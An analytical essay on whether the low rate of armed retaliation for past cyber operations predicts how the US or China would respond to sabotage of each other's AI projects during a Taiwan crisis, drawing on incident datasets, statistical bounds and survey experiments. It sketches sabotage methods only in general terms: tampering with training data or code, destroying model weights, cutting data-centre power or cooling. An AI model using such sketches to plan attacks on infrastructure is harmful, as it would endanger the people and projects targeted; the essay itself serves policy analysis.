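# Do cyber operations escalate? The evidence, and whether it holds for US–China sabotage of AI projects during a Taiwan crisis

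## Cyber operations, escalation and the sabotage of AI projects

A cyber operation is an action by or for a state that uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage another party's systems. States have run such operations against each other for more than two decades, and the victims have almost never responded with armed force. Some scholars conclude that cyber operations carry little risk of war. From this, some strategists infer that the United States and China could use them to hold back each other's work on advanced artificial intelligence without starting a war. Whether that inference is safe depends on what the operations in the scholars' data did, what they hit, and how close the attacker and victim already were to fighting.

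### Kinds of cyber operation

Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, political scientists who helped build one of the main collections of cyber incidents, sort operations into disruption, espionage and degradation in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), a Cato Institute paper. Disruption is short-lived harassment that takes few resources. For instance, after a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian warplane, junk traffic flooded the websites of Turkish state-owned banks and the government. Espionage is the theft of information, as when Russia broke into the US Defense Department's networks in 2008. The victim keeps its data and loses only the secrecy, according to the glossary of the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC). Degradation aims to destroy or do lasting damage to the target's systems. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged the centrifuges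 Iran used to enrich uranium.

Degradation is rare, making up about a tenth of the incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2020 that Ryan Maness and colleagues describe in the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. The University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database Codebook* (2026) instead has a category called sabotage, limited to "intentional, irreparable destruction of information, networks, or devices".

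### What sabotage of an AI project could mean

AI sabotage is a wider idea than Maryland's. It covers any deliberate attempt to delay, corrupt or disable a rival's development of advanced AI, and the means that matter here are mostly cyber. To build a leading model, a company runs many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. During this training run, software adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well. An attacker might tamper with the data or the code so that the model comes out worse than its makers expect, or destroy the stored weights, or cut the power or the cooling of the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a range that runs from covert interference with training to physical strikes on data centres. (The three are an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of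 a data company, and they propose that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening such sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.)

Some of these methods are much more visible than others. Everyone on the site notices a power cut, but corrupted training data can pass for an ordinary bug, and a victim that never learns of the sabotage cannot retaliate for it.

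They also fit the researchers' categories badly. If an intruder shut down a data centre for two days without damaging any chips, a researcher would probably code the incident as disruption, alongside the Turkish bank websites, because the damage was brief and not permanent. A government that thought it was in a close race might consider the two lost days much more serious.

That government would see the data centre as part of a decisive project, meaning a programme that a state believes will settle the future balance of power. The belief can affect what the state does even if it is wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would speed up all later military innovation. A state that had it alone might gain a "strategic monopoly" that left its rivals at its mercy, and they add that fear of this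 outcome could tempt a rival to attack while it still had the chance. But a state that expects its own project to decide its future also has more reason to fight for it than for a bank's website.

### Escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. On this definition, escalation depends on how participants see an act, so an attacker can escalate without meaning to, and the more destructive attack is not always the greater escalation. When NATO bombed Bosnian Serb forces in 1995, planners chose cruise missiles for one target because they suited the job, but Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation. The first American firebombing of Tokyo in 1945 killed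 more people than the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, yet leaders on both sides saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase of the war.

Morgan and colleagues separate three ways in which escalation comes about:

- **Deliberate escalation** is the work of a state that knows it is crossing a threshold and expects to gain by it. Germany turned to unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War in the hope of strangling Britain's economy. Britain fought on, and the United States joined the war.
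- **Inadvertent escalation** follows from a deliberate act whose author did not expect the other side to see it as escalatory. In 1950 United Nations forces under American leadership advanced into North Korea. China had tried to signal that it would intervene, too subtly for Washington to grasp, and then sent its army in.
- **Accidental escalation** follows from effects that those who ordered an operation did not intend. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and the exchange contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

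A state can deter deliberate escalation with threats, but threats don't stop the other side from crossing a threshold it doesn't know about. To prevent that, the state has to say in advance which operations it would regard as serious, which may mean admitting where it is vulnerable.

Fischerkeller (2022) argues in *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?*, an Atlantic Council essay, that cyber operations can cause both kinds of unintended escalation. States have few shared understandings of which cyber operations are acceptable in a crisis, so one side can easily misjudge how the other will interpret an intrusion. Accidents are also a risk because attackers often cannot predict the effects of an operation. Fischerkeller cites three reasons from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Charles Glaser: the target system may be too complex for the attacker to foresee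 what a disruption will do to it, the effects may spread through connected networks, and physical damage may cascade. In one of the essay's examples, an attack on the computers that control a small local power grid does far wider damage because that grid is connected to a large one. An operation meant to cut power to a single data centre could go wrong in the same way.

Truly inadvertent wars are rare, though, as the MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues, and few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorisation. The Korean case is consistent with this, since Washington crossed a threshold unintentionally but China's leaders chose to fight. An American or Chinese armed response to AI sabotage would likewise almost certainly be a deliberate decision, however the sabotage came about.

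### Retaliation and attribution

The question here is whether a government responds to an attack with kinetic retaliation, meaning physical armed force such as an air strike. It can instead hack back, impose sanctions, indict individual hackers or do nothing. When Iran launched a destructive cyber operation against Albania, the Albanian government considered invoking Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which the allies treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, but banned Iranian diplomats from the country instead.

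Before it retaliates, a government has to decide who attacked it and on whose orders, which is called attribution. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a paper from Stanford University, distinguishes between tracing an operation to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible. The machine may be in one country while its operator is in another and works for a third. Naming the responsible party involves political and legal judgement as well as forensic work. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that attribution "is what states make of it", against the common view that it is a technical problem the evidence either solves or doesn't.

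Attackers, too, can never be sure of staying hidden, because investigators draw on spies, intercepted communications, past behaviour and the political situation as well as traces in the network. If an American AI company's systems failed during a confrontation with China, officials in Washington would suspect China before the forensic work had properly begun, and they might be wrong.

### Militarized crises, and why Taiwan

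"Crisis" has a narrower meaning in international relations research than in newspapers. A militarized crisis is a confrontation in which leaders see vital interests at stake, little time to act and a raised chance of war. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, a standard data collection, use nearly the same conditions, as perceived by a state's highest decision-makers: a threat to basic values, finite time to respond and a high probability of military hostilities.

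Most friction between rivals, even when it involves armed forces, falls short of a crisis. Fischerkeller cites a comparison by the political scientist J. Joseph Hewitt, who found that only 23 percent of the militarized disputes in one large dataset included a crisis.

The three attributes change how leaders interpret events. In Fischerkeller's account, an incident that governments might treat as an accident in calmer times is more likely to look suspicious in a crisis, when each side feels hurried and fears that the other is seeking an immediate advantage. For example, a cooling failure at a data centre that engineers would ordinarily handle may be included in the president's briefing when two fleets are facing each other at sea.

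Taiwan is the most likely place for such a crisis between the United States and China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan*, Beijing claims the island, reserves the right to take it by force and is increasing its military pressure, while American statements about defending it contradict each other. In the same think tank's *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025), roughly 620 respondents gave a severe Taiwan crisis involving the United States an even chance in 2026 and rated an armed clash in the South China Sea as unlikely. US officials judged in the autumn of 2026 that China was unlikely to attempt an invasion of Taiwan before 2028, but a blockade or a collision at sea could cause a crisis without one.

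### The question as two probabilities

With these terms in hand, the dispute comes down to a comparison of two conditional probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given":

- **The ordinary case:** P(armed retaliation | an ordinary cyber operation)
- **The crisis case:** P(armed retaliation | sabotage of a decisive project, during a militarized crisis)

The historical record can be strong evidence about the ordinary case. Suppose researchers had 400 independent operations, none of which led to armed retaliation. A common statistical rule of thumb divides three by the number of cases, which would put the true rate of retaliation below 0.75 percent with 95 percent confidence. Real operations are not independent, since the same few rivals carry out most of them, so the actual limit would be looser. For the crisis case, there are no observations or almost none, so the rule gives no useful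 limit.

Anyone who uses the record to judge the crisis case is therefore claiming that it has external validity, meaning that its findings hold outside the conditions in which researchers obtained them. Similarly, even a faultless drug trial on people with mild illness may not show whether the drug would help patients in intensive care.

If the chance of retaliation is ordinarily 0.5 percent, the odds are 1 to 199. If the value of the target multiplied those odds by ten, and the crisis multiplied them by ten again, they would be about 1 to 2, or a chance of one in three. These multipliers are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones, which could be much smaller, and a crisis might even lower the odds if leaders who feared a nuclear war became more careful about using force. But without a reason to think the multipliers are small, the low ordinary rate is little reassurance that retaliation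 would be unlikely in a crisis.

Fischerkeller makes this objection to Valeriano and Jensen, whose research led them to suggest that cyber operations can help calm a crisis. Fischerkeller calls applying findings from day-to-day competition to crises "an unsound scientific practice". A review of the disputes in Valeriano and Jensen's dataset found none that included a crisis as scholars define it.

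That zero is open to argument, because Valeriano and Jensen treat the standoff between Russia and Turkey over the downed warplane as a crisis, and Turkish websites were flooded with junk traffic during it. But counting that case would add little, since flooding a bank's website is far less serious than wrecking a project on which a state has staked its future, and Turkey has no nuclear weapons. Fischerkeller's narrower point is harder to dispute. When the essay appeared, there was no experience of cyber operations in a militarized crisis between two nuclear-armed peers.

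If the record of past cyber operations does not carry over to a Taiwan crisis, the risk that sabotage would lead to war is unmeasured, but that does not make war probable. Any estimate of the risk would have to rest on why states have held back so far and whether those reasons would still apply.

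## The view that cyber operations rarely provoke armed retaliation

Officials and scholars long expected cyber operations to escalate conflicts. Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, warned in 2012 of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Erica Lonergan, a political scientist who studies cyber conflict, recalls in comments for the Atlantic Council that practitioners and academics mostly assumed such operations were dangerously escalatory. Opinion has begun to shift, largely because researchers started to record what states had done to each other and how the victims responded.

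### The first count of incidents

In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11*, the political scientists Valeriano and Maness (2014) tried to list every publicly known cyber incident between rival states in those years. They studied 126 active pairs of rivals, meaning states with a long history of military competition, such as India and Pakistan. They searched Google News, reports, books and testimony, and grouped related incidents into disputes, so a campaign of five attacks would count as five incidents but one dispute. They found 110 incidents and 45 disputes, and only 20 of the 126 pairs had engaged in cyber conflict.

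Valeriano and Maness then checked whether any of the incidents had spilled over into military conflict. In *Cyber Spillover* (2014), a Duck of Minerva blog post written while they were finishing a book on the subject, they compared their list with a standard dataset of militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Three of the 110 incidents were connected to such a dispute. One was part of the quarrel between Japan and China over territory in the East China Sea. Another was a set of defacements of the US State Department's website, which the Syrian government initiated after the American ambassador visited the besieged city of Hama. The hacking did not come before the military dispute in either case.

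One of the 110 incidents that Valeriano and Maness counted did precede armed conflict. Russian hackers defaced Georgian websites and flooded them with traffic around the time of the five-day war in August 2008. Valeriano and Maness deny that this led to the war, and it is hard to disagree, since the two countries were fighting over South Ossetia, a region that had broken away from Georgia. But the count falls to zero only if one accepts that judgement about causes. Such judgements are harder when rivals fight often, because if two neighbours exchange hacks and artillery fire in the same month, a researcher has to decide whether one led to the other.

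### The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset

The list grew into the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset ("dyadic" because it covers pairs of states). Valeriano and Jensen used version 1.5 for their Cato Institute paper. It has 272 operations from 2000 to 2016, of which 148 were espionage, 89 disruption and 35 degradation. (The dataset's makers later gave 266 as the total for version 1.5, and the paper describes its own version as an unfinished update.)

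Each operation has a severity score from one to ten. Level one is probing a network, levels seven and above imply death and lasting damage on a national scale, and level ten is mass death caused directly by the operation. No operation in the data scores above six. Version 1.5 has 205 operations at levels one to three, 52 at level four, 12 at level five and 3 at level six.

Valeriano and Jensen also recorded the most severe cyber response by each victim within a year, and found none in 184 of the 272 cases. They write that responses rarely involve an increase in severity, but their appendix shows that 30 of the 88 responses were more severe than the original operation, 39 matched it and 19 were milder. However, 20 of those 30 increases were responses to operations at the two lowest severity levels, where a slightly more severe response matters little. Victims of operations at level four or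 higher responded 28 times and exceeded the original severity only once. This supports the view better than the paper's own summary does, because it concerns the more serious operations.

In the appendix's data, victims hit back in cyberspace most often after sabotage. They did so after 17 of the 35 degradations (49 percent), compared with 34 percent of the disruptions and 28 percent of the espionage cases. Governments seem to take damage to their systems more seriously than theft from them.

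All of these are cyber responses. The appendix does not record air strikes, and according to a footnote, states may have responded by other means. The tables therefore can't show that none of the 272 operations drew an armed response. The evidence for that claim is the earlier comparison with militarized disputes, which ends in 2011, and researchers' general knowledge of the cases. The claim is probably correct, because a government that bombed another country over a hack would want the world to know why, and scholars have been looking for such a case for years. Lonergan (2022) writes in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* that hundreds of incidents have occurred between rivals and that none escalated to war. This is slightly weaker than the claim that none drew an armed response, since a single air strike might fall short of war.

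Version 2.0 extends the coverage to 2020 and contains 433 incidents, according to its creators' article for the Modern War Institute. About a tenth are degradations, which implies roughly 46. Level four now has 115 incidents, or 27 percent of the total, up from 19 percent in the version that Valeriano and Jensen used. There are still few incidents at levels five and six and none higher. In *The Dynamics of Restraint*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Herrmann (2023) argues from the same data that restraint between rivals weakened after 2012. If so, this partly supports the view that cyber operations rarely provoke armed retaliation, because states were attacking each other somewhat more severely and armed retaliation still did not follow.

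The totals depend heavily on the rules for inclusion. The Dyadic dataset excludes operations by criminals and operations between states that are not rivals. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents V.1.2* (2024), which has wider rules, lists 2,889 incidents from January 2000 to the start of May 2024. If anything, the restriction to rivals makes the low rate of armed retaliation more notable, since rivals are the states most likely to fight.

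### How the United States responded to four rivals

Case studies can show what a government considered doing and rejected, which counts cannot. The fullest set is in "Patterns of Escalation in Cyberspace", a chapter of Erica and Shawn Lonergan's book *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023). The Lonergans combined several repositories of incidents, looked for the cases in which escalation was most likely, and traced US dealings with China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

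The United States responded to a decade of Chinese cyber espionage with diplomacy, then with indictments of individual hackers and economic measures. After Russia interfered in the 2016 presidential election, the Obama administration expelled 35 diplomats, closed two Russian facilities and imposed sanctions. It considered but decided against retaliating in cyberspace, according to press reports that Lonergan cites. The United States did use a cyber operation to protect the 2018 midterm elections, but it only temporarily disrupted the Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake social media accounts for Russia. The Lonergans found the United States more willing to use cyber operations against North Korea and Iran, which are weaker. They judge that none of this activity could reasonably count as escalation.

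Even very damaging cyberattacks have rarely provoked armed retaliation. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russia released in Ukraine in 2017, spread worldwide and caused more than $10 billion in damage. The United States and its allies took months to blame Russia publicly and then imposed sanctions. South Korea, whose army faces North Korea's across a fortified border, has suffered at least four major cyberattacks from the North, including one in 2013 that disrupted banks and broadcasters across the country. Its governments did little more than name or hint at the culprit.

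The Lonergans tested their argument on the cases most likely to escalate, and the evidence still supported it. But the United States is a party to all four rivalries, so the chapter's findings may reflect the habits of American presidents as much as the effects of cyber operations. The Chinese case is also mostly about spying by China, so it offers little evidence of how leaders in Beijing would respond if the United States destroyed something they cared about.

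### Hacking and fighting as separate activities

Even if victims don't retaliate with force, cyber operations could still be related to war in other ways. Kostyuk and Gartzke (2022), in *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, test two possibilities. Cyber operations might complement military ones, as when an attacker hacks a radar to disable it just before its bombers arrive. Or they might substitute for them, as when a state hacks a factory that it would otherwise have bombed. A wave of hacking would be a sign that fighting was near in the first case, and that a state had found a way to avoid fighting in the second.

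Kostyuk and Gartzke analysed the cyber and military campaigns of rival states from 2000 to 2010 and found that states mostly tended to use the two kinds of operation independently. They offer two reasons. First, an attacker needs a long time to find a weakness in a particular network and can't easily time the result to suit an army's advance. Second, hacking is good for stealing secrets and influencing opinion, but a state that wants its neighbour's land has to send soldiers. They did find an indirect connection, in that countries with more internet access are more often involved in cyber conflict, as attacker or victim, and, they argue, are less inclined to fight conventionally.

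This is only supporting evidence on the question of retaliation. If victims had regularly responded to hacking with force, cyber and military campaigns would have tended to occur together, and on the whole they didn't. But an average over eleven years can easily hide a few exceptions. Kostyuk and Gartzke mention Georgia, where hacking accompanied an invasion, and Stuxnet, which they regard as a substitute for Israeli air strikes. They say their analysis is about the general relationship and does not explain individual cases, and a sabotage campaign against a leading AI project would be an unusual case.

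### Cyber operations in the wars since 2022

Many forecasters were wrong about how Russia would use cyberattacks against Ukraine. Some predicted that it would hack Ukraine instead of invading, and others that it would open the invasion with a crippling cyberattack. Hackers defaced about 70 Ukrainian websites in January 2022 and disrupted the country's largest commercial bank in February, but the bank restored its services within hours. On the day of the invasion, an attack knocked out much of a satellite internet network run by the American company Viasat. In late March, another attack cut the traffic of Ukrtelecom, a national internet provider, to 13 percent of its pre-war level, but it too recovered quickly. Kostyuk and Gartzke conclude that none of these attacks had much effect on the fighting. All sides also used computer networks to spy on a large scale (Carnegie Endowment 2023).

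In an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, US Air Force officer Derek Ray found no sign that cyberattacks had caused escalation in Ukraine, the Israel–Hamas war or the Israel–Iran war, although attacks on the Kerch bridge and air strikes in Lebanon had. Hamas began its cyberattacks on Israel twelve minutes after starting its assault on 7 October 2023. When Israel bombed Iran in June 2025, it apparently waited almost a week before any major cyberattack. A pro-Israeli group claimed responsibility for attacks on an Iranian bank and a cryptocurrency exchange, and hackers probably put anti-government messages on Iranian state television.

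Wartime hacking is weak evidence about whether cyberattacks would start a war, though it can show that they add little to one already under way. Once two states are bombing each other, neither needs a cyberattack as a reason to use force, and it would be difficult to tell which air strike was a reply to which hack. The same applies to the American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026.

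Countries that were not fighting provide more useful evidence. The attack on Viasat's network also cut off users elsewhere in Europe and took thousands of wind turbines offline in Germany, a NATO member, while the attacker was at war in a country bordering the alliance. The German government described the effect as "cyber collateral damage", and neither Germany nor its allies responded with force. The damage in Germany was small and apparently unintended, which made restraint easier.

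Ukraine also illustrates how an attacker can start a war after its cyber operations fail, even if the victim does not retaliate. Russia had spent nearly a decade trying to wear down Ukraine with cyberattacks and propaganda. When that failed, it turned to what Wilde, in a paper on the Russian campaign, calls brute force. Kostyuk and Gartzke interpret the invasion similarly. Ukraine's restraint did not prevent a war, because Russia still wanted what it had failed to get by hacking. A dataset of victims' responses would not include this kind of escalation.

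### Two air strikes on hackers

Anyone who says that states never answer hacking with bombs will soon hear about two counterexamples.

In August 2015 an American drone strike in Raqqa, Syria, killed Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who had joined the Islamic State. Hussain had helped publish personal details of about 1,300 American military and government employees and had urged sympathisers to attack them. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's cyber unit, after the unit had attempted a cyberattack on Israeli targets. The Israeli military said it had already stopped the cyberattack by technical means.

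Neither strike started a conflict. The United States had been bombing the Islamic State in Syria for almost a year, and Hussain was a recruiter and propagandist as well as a hacker, so American forces would have had reason to kill him even if he had never hacked anything. Israel struck the cyber unit during two days when armed groups in Gaza fired hundreds of rockets and Israel hit hundreds of other targets. It isn't clear that the attempted hack was why Israel struck the unit's building that weekend.

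The two air strikes also targeted armed groups, not states. These groups had no air force or nuclear weapons and were already doing what they could to hurt the countries that bombed them, so an American or Israeli leader could order the strike without worrying much about retaliation. The strikes do rule out one explanation for why armed retaliation is rare, that governments always consider bombing an improper response to hacking. But they provide almost no evidence about how often a state would bomb another state in response to a cyber operation.

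### How low a rate the record supports

Suppose, then, that no operation in the data drew armed force from the victim. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a rough ceiling on the true rate. For the exact one, let p be the chance that any one operation draws an armed response, and assume for the moment that the operations are independent of each other. The chance that none of n operations draws one is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

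p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For all 272 operations in version 1.5 the bound is about 1.1 percent. It is much looser for the operations that most resemble sabotage.

| Operations with no armed response | n | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents, version 2.0 | 433 | 0.7% |
| All incidents, version 1.5 | 272 | 1.1% |
| Degradations, version 2.0 | about 46 | 6.3% |
| Degradations, version 1.5 | 35 | 8.2% |
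| Severity five or six, version 1.5 | 15 | 18.1% |
| Severity six, version 1.5 | 3 | 63.2% |

These figures are upper limits, not estimates, so they don't imply that one in twelve degradations leads to an air strike. But 35 cases without armed retaliation can't rule out a rate of 5 percent, and a 5 percent risk is high for an attack meant to start no war. The familiar reassurance that hundreds of incidents have passed without armed retaliation depends on the 237 operations in version 1.5 that were espionage or disruption. Those operations bear on sabotage only if victims treat stealing a file and wrecking a machine as roughly the same kind of event, and the higher rate of cyber responses to degradation suggests that they don't. In early 2014 Valeriano and Maness knew of only one incident that had done physical damage, Stuxnet. For a single case the formula gives an upper limit of 95 percent,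 which is too high to be informative.

The bounds in the table are also too low because real operations are not independent. Several incidents often belong to one campaign, and the victim makes a single decision about how to respond to all of them. In the 2014 data, the bound is 2.7 percent if all 110 incidents are independent and 6.4 percent if the 45 disputes are the proper unit. If each of the 20 pairs of rivals has a settled way of dealing with the other, there are only 20 independent observations, and the bound is 13.9 percent per pair, not per incident. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Governments also learn from one another's experience. Once a few destructive attacks had passed without an armed response, later attackers knew roughly what they could get away with, and later victims had a precedent for holding back.

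Counting the disputed Georgian war as an armed response would raise the upper bound on the rate of armed retaliation, based on 110 incidents, from 2.7 to 4.2 percent. The choice of unit of analysis changes the bound more than that.

### Incidents that nobody reported

Most cyber operations are secret, and Valeriano and Jensen accept that there must be countless others for every one they know of. *Roundtable, Volume XI, No. 7* (Choucri, Burton and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the book that Valeriano and Maness had written from their data, and the main complaint was that so many operations were missing. One reviewer, the political scientist Paul Diehl, found it hard to believe that rival states had produced little more than a hundred incidents in a decade, when one study had counted 160 successful attacks a week on American companies alone. Diehl also doubted that the missing incidents resembled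 the known ones. Journalists report successful attacks more often than failed ones, and Western outlets notice a Chinese attack on the United States more readily than an American attack on China or an attack by one minor power on another.

Unrecorded operations are a serious problem for measuring how often cyber conflict occurs. They matter less for the rate of armed retaliation, because a missile strike is much harder to hide than a hack. If thousands of unknown operations took place and none led to visible fighting, the true rate of retaliation is lower than the datasets suggest. Valeriano and Maness (2018) point out in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* that failed attempts and unnoticed intrusions are difficult or impossible to observe. They also ask whether an attack can coerce a victim who doesn't know about it, and such an attack can't provoke the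 victim either.

Two kinds of case missing from the record would still count against the view. A government might answer a secret cyberattack with secret violence, such as an assassination or an unexplained explosion, and outsiders would not connect the two. Or it might bomb an enemy for several reasons at once and leave the hack out of its public explanation, to avoid admitting how much damage the hackers had done. Open sources can't show how common such cases are. They seem unlikely to be very common, because leaks are frequent and both sides would have to keep quiet. But with only 35 degradations to count from, two or three hidden cases would be enough to change the result.

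### Attacks that states chose not to make

A bigger problem, which better reporting would not fix, is that attackers choose which operations to launch. Valeriano and Maness attribute the mildness of cyber conflict to restraint. They argue that states avoid the most damaging operations partly because they fear retaliation, including military retaliation. If so, the attacks most likely to start a war are missing from the data because states feared that outcome and did not launch them.

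Suppose states consider 300 operations, of which 270 would never provoke an armed response and 30 would do so half the time. If attackers can tell the two groups apart and drop the dangerous 30, researchers will find 270 operations and no armed retaliation, and the formula will give an upper bound of 1.1 percent on the rate. That bound is right for the operations that took place, but a strategist who applied it to one of the other 30 would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 45.

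Jon Lindsay, another reviewer in the collection by Choucri and colleagues, noticed a tension in Valeriano and Maness's argument. They doubt that deterrence works in cyberspace, yet they repeatedly say that states avoid extreme attacks for fear of a military response, which is deterrence. Anyone who uses their findings to argue for sabotage has to account for that fear. If it explains why there were no severe attacks, it can't also be groundless when somebody plans one, unless states have been mistaken about the danger all along.

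Another, less worrying explanation for the gap is that severe operations don't work. In the Cato Institute paper, Valeriano and Jensen argue that states use aggressive operations sparingly for this reason, as only 11 of the 272 operations seem to have won even a temporary concession. Diehl similarly suspects that hacking is of little use in disputes over territory, which is what most rivals quarrel about. If attackers skipped severe operations because they were useless, the skipped ones need not have been unusually dangerous, and the data would include few severe operations without being misleading. Both explanations probably hold some of the time. But uselessness is a weaker explanation for AI sabotage, where the attacker wants delay rather than a concession and might well think that a severe operation would work.

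Nuclear weapons may also be keeping the rate of armed retaliation down. Valeriano and Maness cite work by Pytlak and Mitchell in which the best predictor of cyber conflict between rivals was the presence of nuclear weapons, not the intensity of the rivalry. Governments have strong reasons not to bomb a nuclear-armed enemy, even in response to a cyber operation. Some of the restraint in the datasets may therefore have little to do with cyber operations themselves, and at least that part would also apply to the United States and China.

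More incident data like this would give a tighter bound on how often ordinary cyber operations provoke armed retaliation, but it would still include few severe operations as long as attackers keep avoiding them. To study how people would respond to destructive cyberattacks, researchers have had to ask them about hypothetical ones.

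## The view that leaders and publics treat cyberattacks as less than armed force

With hypothetical attacks, unlike real incidents, researchers can keep the damage the same, change only the weapon, and see whether people want a different response. If people do, victims may have held back in the past partly because of how they regard hacking, and not just because most hacks were mild.

A firebreak is a line between kinds of weapon that leaders are reluctant to cross, however much damage the weapons on either side do. The best-known one separates nuclear weapons from all others, and was visible in the reaction to Hiroshima. According to the firebreak thesis about cyber operations, a similar line separates computer code from physical force. On this view, a government that would send bombers if a missile knocked out a power station would instead hack back, impose sanctions or expel diplomats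 if hackers did it.

On the opposing view, victims respond to the effects of an attack and care little about the means. A state that wrecks a rival's AI data centre by hacking its cooling system should then expect roughly the response that an air raid would bring, rather than the milder one it could expect if victims treat cyberattacks as less than armed force.

### Changing only the weapon

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published the best-known test of this view in 2019. They told Americans about an attack on a US power plant and varied whether the attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear means. People were less willing to retaliate with force after the cyberattack, even when they thought the attacks were comparable in size.

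Fischerkeller describes the result differently, saying that participants who could escalate by the same means as the attacker were far more reluctant to do so when the means was cyber. That would be a reluctance to launch cyberattacks, whereas most researchers cite the experiment as evidence of a reluctance to punish them. An attacker should find a reluctance to launch cyberattacks less reassuring, since people may hesitate to use cyber weapons because they think them dangerous.

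A poll about a real hack suggests that Americans are less willing to retaliate for hacking than for a physical attack. Russian spies had broken into US government agencies through software made by SolarWinds. According to The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, 42 percent of Americans wanted offensive retaliation, whether cyber or physical. When pollsters instead described a "physical, in-person attack" in which Russian-sponsored agents stole large amounts of personal data, more than two thirds did. Some of this gap of at least 25 points may come from the wording, because "in-person attack" suggests violence in a way that "hack" does not.

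People may treat a cyberattack as less serious than an armed attack that does the same damage because it is harder to see. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) cites a survey of political elites in the United States, Singapore and India by Erik Lin-Greenberg, who argues that people rank an action as more escalatory when it is physically present and easy to see. Another possible reason is that few people understand how a cyberattack works, but researchers disagree about the effect of this ignorance. Some expect it to make people cautious, while others expect it to cause fear and a wish for decisive action.

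### Deaths, money and blame

In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) varied both the means of attack and the harm it caused. Their October 2018 experiment had 1,848 participants in the United States, Britain and Israel, and all but a control group watched a realistic television news report. In some versions terrorists derailed a train, killing seven passengers, and in others they stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. The attackers used either cyber or conventional means, and in the cyber versions nobody yet knew who they were. Participants then rated their support for cyber strikes and missile strikes on a scale from one to six.

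| Average support for retaliation (1 to 6) | Seven deaths | Theft, no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Conventional attack | 3.42 | 3.23 |

Results from Shandler and colleagues suggest that deaths raise public demand for retaliation whatever the weapon, and that people want modestly less retaliation for a cyberattack than for a conventional one. After adjustment for age, politics and other characteristics, support for retaliation was about 0.22 points lower for a cyberattack when nobody died and 0.15 points lower when seven people did. Shandler and colleagues conclude that there is a lethality threshold, with the two kinds of attack prompting about the same demand for retaliation once somebody dies. The gap in the fatal case did just miss statistical significance, but it is not much smaller than the gap in the nonfatal case, so the results don't clearly show a threshold.

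People's politics had a larger effect. One step to the right on a seven-point political scale raised support by about 0.25 points, more than switching from a cyber to a conventional attack did. Among the Americans, the type of attack made no statistically significant difference. With about 120 Americans per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, but it gives no clear sign of a firebreak in the United States, whose response to Chinese sabotage is at issue.

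Most forms of AI sabotage would kill nobody, so on this evidence the public would demand less retaliation than after a deadly attack. But the researchers also found that news of an attack raised support for retaliation more through anger than through anxiety or a sense of threat. Deaths are one cause of anger, but people might also be furious at a foreign state for wrecking a project that their government had called vital to the nation's future. We can't infer how furious from their reactions to a derailed train or a stolen credit card.

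Other surveys confirm that the firebreak can fail. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of an attack to measure how much each affects people's choices. Americans generally preferred retaliation in kind, as the firebreak thesis predicts, but they became willing to go further as deaths and economic damage increased. They also wanted harsher measures against state agencies and terrorist groups. According to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), the relationship between harm and retaliation was not linear, and large numbers of deaths were among the harms that produced the most drastic demands.

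*Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) disputes the importance of damage. Its experiment varied an attack's means, its effects, and the timing and certainty of attribution. The public strongly supported retaliation regardless of the attack's scale. Covertness, meaning how sure the government was of the attacker's identity and when it knew, mattered most. The conflict with other experiments may be less direct than it looks, because they used different scenarios and measures of retaliation, but the role of damage is less settled than the lethality threshold would suggest.

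Findings on attribution are more consistent. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, an experiment with 2,025 Americans, people supported retaliation less when they were less certain who the attacker was, though they gave rivals the benefit of the doubt less often than allies. Kreps and Das found in *Warring from the virtual to the real* that Americans are more willing to retaliate when Democrats and Republicans agree on who was responsible. Suspicion of China is one of the few things the two parties often agree on, so secrecy would probably protect a Chinese saboteur less than, say, a French one.

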